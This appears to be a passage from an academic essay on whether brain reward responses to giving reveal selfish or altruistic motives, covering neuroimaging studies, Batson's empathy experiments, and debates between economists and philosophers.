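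Some researchers make a broader claim, that the brain values money, food and other people's welfare in a common currency. They reason that someone who must choose between $10 for herself and $25 for a food bank has to compare them somehow. In the theory as Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) describe it in *The valuation system*, the brain places the options on a common scale so that the person can pick the best. The evidence comes mainly from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where the value of donations and the value of snacks activated overlapping areas. A 2013 study that decoded patterns of activity supports a common scale in only part of this region. According to Speer and colleagues, it found that the upper part tracked value whatever the type of item, while the lower part used separate areas for different types.

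Overlap between two maps is weak evidence of a common currency, because different neurons in the same voxel might respond to the two kinds of value. A much harder test is whether the signals match the rate at which a person trades one kind for the other. If a woman is indifferent between $10 for herself and $25 for the food bank, the two should produce the same signal in her brain, and adding a dollar to either should make its signal the stronger one.

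Reward signals from different experiments can't be compared directly as measures of value, because the brain seems to adjust values to the options available. In one model, divisive normalisation, the signal for each option is its value divided by the total value of all the options. A gift worth 10 alongside another option worth 10 gives a signal of 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. If the other option is worth 40, the same gift gives a signal of 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2.

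People could be unselfish even if their brains valued everything in a common currency. Someone who cared only about others would still have to choose between giving to a food bank and giving to a children's hospital, and would need to compare them on one scale. That scale would reflect how much the person values each outcome, whatever the reason.

### Can giving be rewarding and unselfish?

Psychological egoism is the view that people's ultimate goal is always their own good. Psychological egoists accept that people help one another and often want to, but hold that people want this only as a means to some benefit for themselves, such as pleasure or relief from guilt. Brain scans that link giving to reward seem to support this view because they appear to show such a benefit.

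A reward can be connected with an act in several ways. It may be the goal, as when someone gives in order to feel good. It may be a by-product, as when someone wants a hungry child to eat and is pleased when the child does. Or it may be a learning signal that makes the person more likely to help next time but played no part in the decision to help this time. All three could produce the same activity in the accumbens.

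Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, made the main argument against egoism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). Butler argued that people get pleasure from things because they already want them. A hungry person enjoys food because hunger is a desire for food, and if people wanted nothing except pleasure, hardly anything could please them. Likewise, someone who is pleased that a stranger is better off must already have wanted this. On this argument, the 2007 finding that the striatum responded to a food bank's gains is evidence that the women cared about the food bank.

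Butler's argument does not fully refute egoism. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that a desire for pleasure or for relief from hunger may cause the desire for food, and eating then brings pleasure. Some pleasures, such as an unexpected pleasant smell, also need no prior desire. But Butler does show that enjoying an act is compatible with doing it for someone else's sake, so we cannot infer a selfish motive from a reward response.

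Suppose a donor must choose between two options. In the first, the food bank receives $50, but she will always believe that it received nothing. In the second, it receives nothing, but she will believe that her gift arrived and will enjoy the thought. A donor who gives for the feeling should choose the second, while one who wants hungry people to eat should choose the first. A defender of egoism can answer that the donor picks the real gift to avoid a pang of guilt at the moment of choosing the false belief. That is possible, but she would then be giving up a lasting pleasure to escape a brief discomfort.

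Scanner experiments never separate whether a gift arrived from whether the donor believes it did. When Kuss and colleagues cancelled some gifts, the accumbens response fell, but the donors learned about every cancellation. The result shows either that they cared whether the money arrived or that they cared about being able to think it had.

### Batson's experiments on empathy

Psychologists have tried to test egoism through behaviour. Daniel Batson and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 1981, in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* Forty-four women watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another woman, "Elaine", receiving painful electric shocks. After two of the ten rounds, the experimenter offered each participant the chance to take Elaine's place.

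Half of the participants could leave at once if they refused to take Elaine's shocks, and the others would have to keep watching her. To increase empathy, the team also led half of the participants to believe that Elaine's interests and values were much like their own. A person who helps only to end her own distress should leave when she can, since leaving is less painful than taking the shocks. A person who wants Elaine's suffering to stop should help in either case, because leaving would not end it.

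| | Could leave at once | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% helped | 82% helped |
| Elaine seemed different | 18% helped | 64% helped |

Each group had only 11 women, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern is clear. An easy exit made a large difference among women who had little in common with Elaine and hardly any among those who felt they resembled her.

Participants who left the room would still remember Elaine, so critics looked for personal benefits of helping that leaving would not provide. Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Batson's group replied with an experiment in which some people expected something else to lift their mood soon, and those who felt empathy were still willing to help. In another experiment by the group, people who felt empathy were about as pleased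 when someone else relieved the victim's need as when they did it themselves. A warm glow does not predict this result, which is the behavioural counterpart of a reward response to compulsory transfers.

Each experiment rules out one selfish benefit as the motive for helping, and someone who thinks all motives are selfish can always propose another. These experiments are still useful, because each new proposal must also explain all the earlier results. The experiments also suit the question better than most brain scans do, because researchers change what people can get by helping and see whether they still help.

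### What evolution designed a feeling for

An evolutionary explanation of a reward response does not describe the person's motive. Natural selection favoured parents who looked after their children, because the children carried the parents' genes. But parents don't look after their children in order to spread their genes, and most parents in history had never heard of genes. Biologists distinguish the ultimate explanation of a trait, which is why it evolved, from the proximate one, which is how it works in the individual.

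De Quervain and colleagues think that altruistic punishment evolved because it kept groups cooperative, and that the satisfaction of punishing gets people to do it. Trivers's theory is likewise about why cooperative feelings evolved, and it does not imply that people who cooperate are secretly calculating future returns.

Showing that cooperation benefited groups or species in the past would not show that people today cooperate for the good of others, either. A trait can help others even when the motive behind it is selfish, as when someone keeps promises only for fear of a bad reputation.

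### Before the choice and after it

Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from the moment when players learn what their partners did, after they have made their own choices. A reward response at that moment can show that the player welcomes the result, but the same response could follow a choice made out of habit, kindness or greed.

If the reward response is a learning signal, it can be largest when the reward did the least to motivate the act. Suppose someone who has never volunteered agrees to spend a morning at a food bank because a friend asks. The volunteer expects no enjoyment and gets 10 units of it, a prediction error of +10. If each visit is equally enjoyable and the learning rate is 0.3, the expected enjoyment is 3 before the second visit, 5.1 before the third and 6.6 before the fourth. Enjoyment cannot have been the reason for the first visit, when the response was largest.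 By the fourth, the volunteer may be going partly for the enjoyment, but the response to it will have shrunk to 3.4.

Brain activity before a choice is more likely to be part of the reason for it than activity afterward, so the caudate activity of the men who punished for free is more informative than a response to seeing a partner lose money. But timing alone is not enough to identify a motive. Activity before a gift may track how much a person values giving, and people can value giving for the sake of the charity, the warm glow or their reputation.

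### Reading motives from connections between regions

In 2016 a team in Zurich tried to identify the motive behind an altruistic act from brain scans. Both groups in its experiment made the same kind of choice, sacrificing some of their own money so that a partner received more. The 18 people in the empathy group had earlier watched one partner receive painful shocks, while the 16 in the reciprocity group had seen a partner give up money to spare them from shocks. As a baseline, everyone also had a second partner who had done nothing in particular, and everyone received the same number of shocks.

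Both experiences made people more generous to the partner in question than to the baseline partner, by about the same amount. In both groups, the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum were more active during altruistic choices for that partner than for the baseline partner. No region's activity differed between the groups, even at the very lenient uncorrected threshold of *p* < 0.05.

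The team then estimated how strongly activity in each of the three regions influenced the others, which gave seven numbers per person: four for connections between regions and three for outside inputs. An algorithm trained on the other participants' numbers guessed each person's group correctly 68% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. With activity levels alone, it did no better than chance (55%). The connection most useful for telling the groups apart ran from the insula to the ventral striatum. It was positive in the reciprocity group and slightly negative in the empathy group, and it was stronger in people who liked the kind partner more (*r* = 0.59).

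Activity in the ventral striatum during a generous choice did not distinguish two groups with different reasons to be generous. This is the most direct evidence that such activity reveals little about the motive. A larger sample might have shown a difference, but it would have to be subtle.

It is less certain that the connections reveal motives. The algorithm identified which experience people had been through, and those experiences differed in more than the motives the team wanted to create. One group had just seen a person suffer, and the other had just been rescued. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) distinguishes a pattern that predicts a mental process from one that implements it, just as a fever can predict an infection without causing it, and argues that researchers often show only the prediction. The Zurich team say their result gives insight into the mechanism because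 their algorithm used models of how the regions interact. Those models are more informative than a list of active voxels, but they are still estimates fitted to correlations in the BOLD signal.

The accuracy figures would also be lower outside the laboratory. Accuracy rose to 77% when the algorithm used the three most useful connections, but the team had picked those three from the results of the same 34 people. The algorithm also only had to choose between two equally likely motives. If reciprocity lay behind one generous act in five, and the algorithm was right 68% of the time whichever motive was present, an act it labelled reciprocal would have only a 35% chance of being reciprocal. Most real gifts could also come from motives that the experiment did not include.

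### Do economists need brain data?

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that brain scans have no bearing on economic theories. On their view, a utility function is a summary of a person's choices. Economists who say that a donor maximises U(*x*, *G*, *g*) mean that the donor chooses as if following that formula, and do not claim that anything in the brain computes it, so brain data can neither support nor refute the theory. If two theories of giving predict different choices, economists should observe which choices people make. If the theories predict the same choices in every situation, the difference between them does not matter to economics. Gul and Pesendorfer also deny that standard economics assumes people choose whatever makes them happiest, so on their view a measure of happiness would not test standard economics either.

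Colin Camerer, who had helped to found neuroeconomics, answered in *The Case for Mindful Economics* (2008). He and others who share this view point out that theories that fit the choices observed so far can make different predictions about new situations, and that knowing how people reach decisions can help economists guess which theory will hold there. They compare the individual with the firm, which economists once treated as a single profit-maximising agent. Economists learned a great deal when they began to study the managers, workers and contracts inside it.

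The research on giving offers some support to each side. Economists rejected pure altruism as an explanation of giving after observing how much people gave when others gave more, and the best estimates of warm glow also come from choices. Brain scans have added little to this work. They also added little in a study by Brian Knutson and colleagues, who scanned students deciding which products to buy. What the students said they liked predicted their decisions better than brain activity did, and adding brain activity to their stated preferences raised the share of variation explained from 52.8% to 53.3%.

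Camerer's side has a better case where people have no choice. A tax that funds a food bank may please some taxpayers, but paying it doesn't reveal this, because they have to pay. The 2007 experiment used compulsory transfers to try to measure that pleasure. Economists could also let people vote on the tax, which would make it a choice again, although people also have other motives for voting.

*Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, by Bucher, Yan and colleagues, describes a project to join the two approaches. Economists infer preferences from choices by checking whether the choices obey rules of consistency. Bucher and colleagues extend this method to the BOLD signal in the ventral striatum, which they treat as a measure of reward prediction error. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean had earlier worked out rules that such a signal must obey. For example, if one prize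 produces a larger signal than another when both are possible results of a lottery, it should do so whatever the odds. Prizes that someone is certain to receive should all produce the same signal, because none of them is a surprise.

Researchers could use the rules to test the warm-glow findings more strictly by running lotteries in which the prize was either $10 for the participant or $25 for a charity, and varying the odds. If the charity's win produced the larger signal at some odds and the smaller one at others, the signal could not be a prediction error for a single kind of reward. If the same prize produced the larger signal at all odds, researchers could reasonably say that activity in the ventral striatum reflects a ranking of the two outcomes, and then check whether people's choices follow the same ranking.

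### Is giving rational because it is rewarding?

Mayr and colleagues also used the scanning results to answer a philosophical question, whether giving is rational. They argued that it is, because giving activates regions that respond to things people value and so has utility for the giver. Mukherjee (2013), in *Concerns with attempts by neuroeconomics to answer the philosophical question*, objected to each step of this argument. The first step relies on reverse inference, and the rest depend on the word "utility", which has two meanings. Decision utility is what a person's choices show they want, and experienced utility is how good the result feels. A scan might bear on how good giving feels, but economists who call a choice rational usually mean that it is consistent with the person's other choices.

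Mukherjee also points out that the accumbens can respond to expected losses, so the women in the 2007 experiment might have experienced the food bank's gains as losses to themselves. This is unlikely, because the relevant transfers cost them nothing and the women whose brains responded more to the food bank's gains gave more often when they had the choice. If the response had marked a loss, they should have given less. Mukherjee's objection to averaging six regions is harder to answer.

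Even if every claim about the brain is true, the fact that giving is rewarding does not make it rational. People can find things rewarding that they have good reason to avoid, such as smoking. And some philosophers hold that giving can be rational with no reward at all. Immanuel Kant thought that reason itself requires people to help others, and Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* that another person's interests can directly give someone a reason to act, without any desire or benefit of their own. On either view, giving would be no less rational if the accumbens did not respond.

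Economists can test whether people's choices are rational, in the sense of fitting a stable set of preferences, without a brain scanner. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller had people divide money with an anonymous partner at various prices. In some choices, each dollar a person gave up brought the partner several dollars, and in others less than one. Andreoni and Miller then checked for contradictions, such as choosing one division over a second when both were available and later choosing the second when the first was available and cheaper. More than 98% of the participants chose consistently, although their preferences ranged from complete selfishness to equal sharing.
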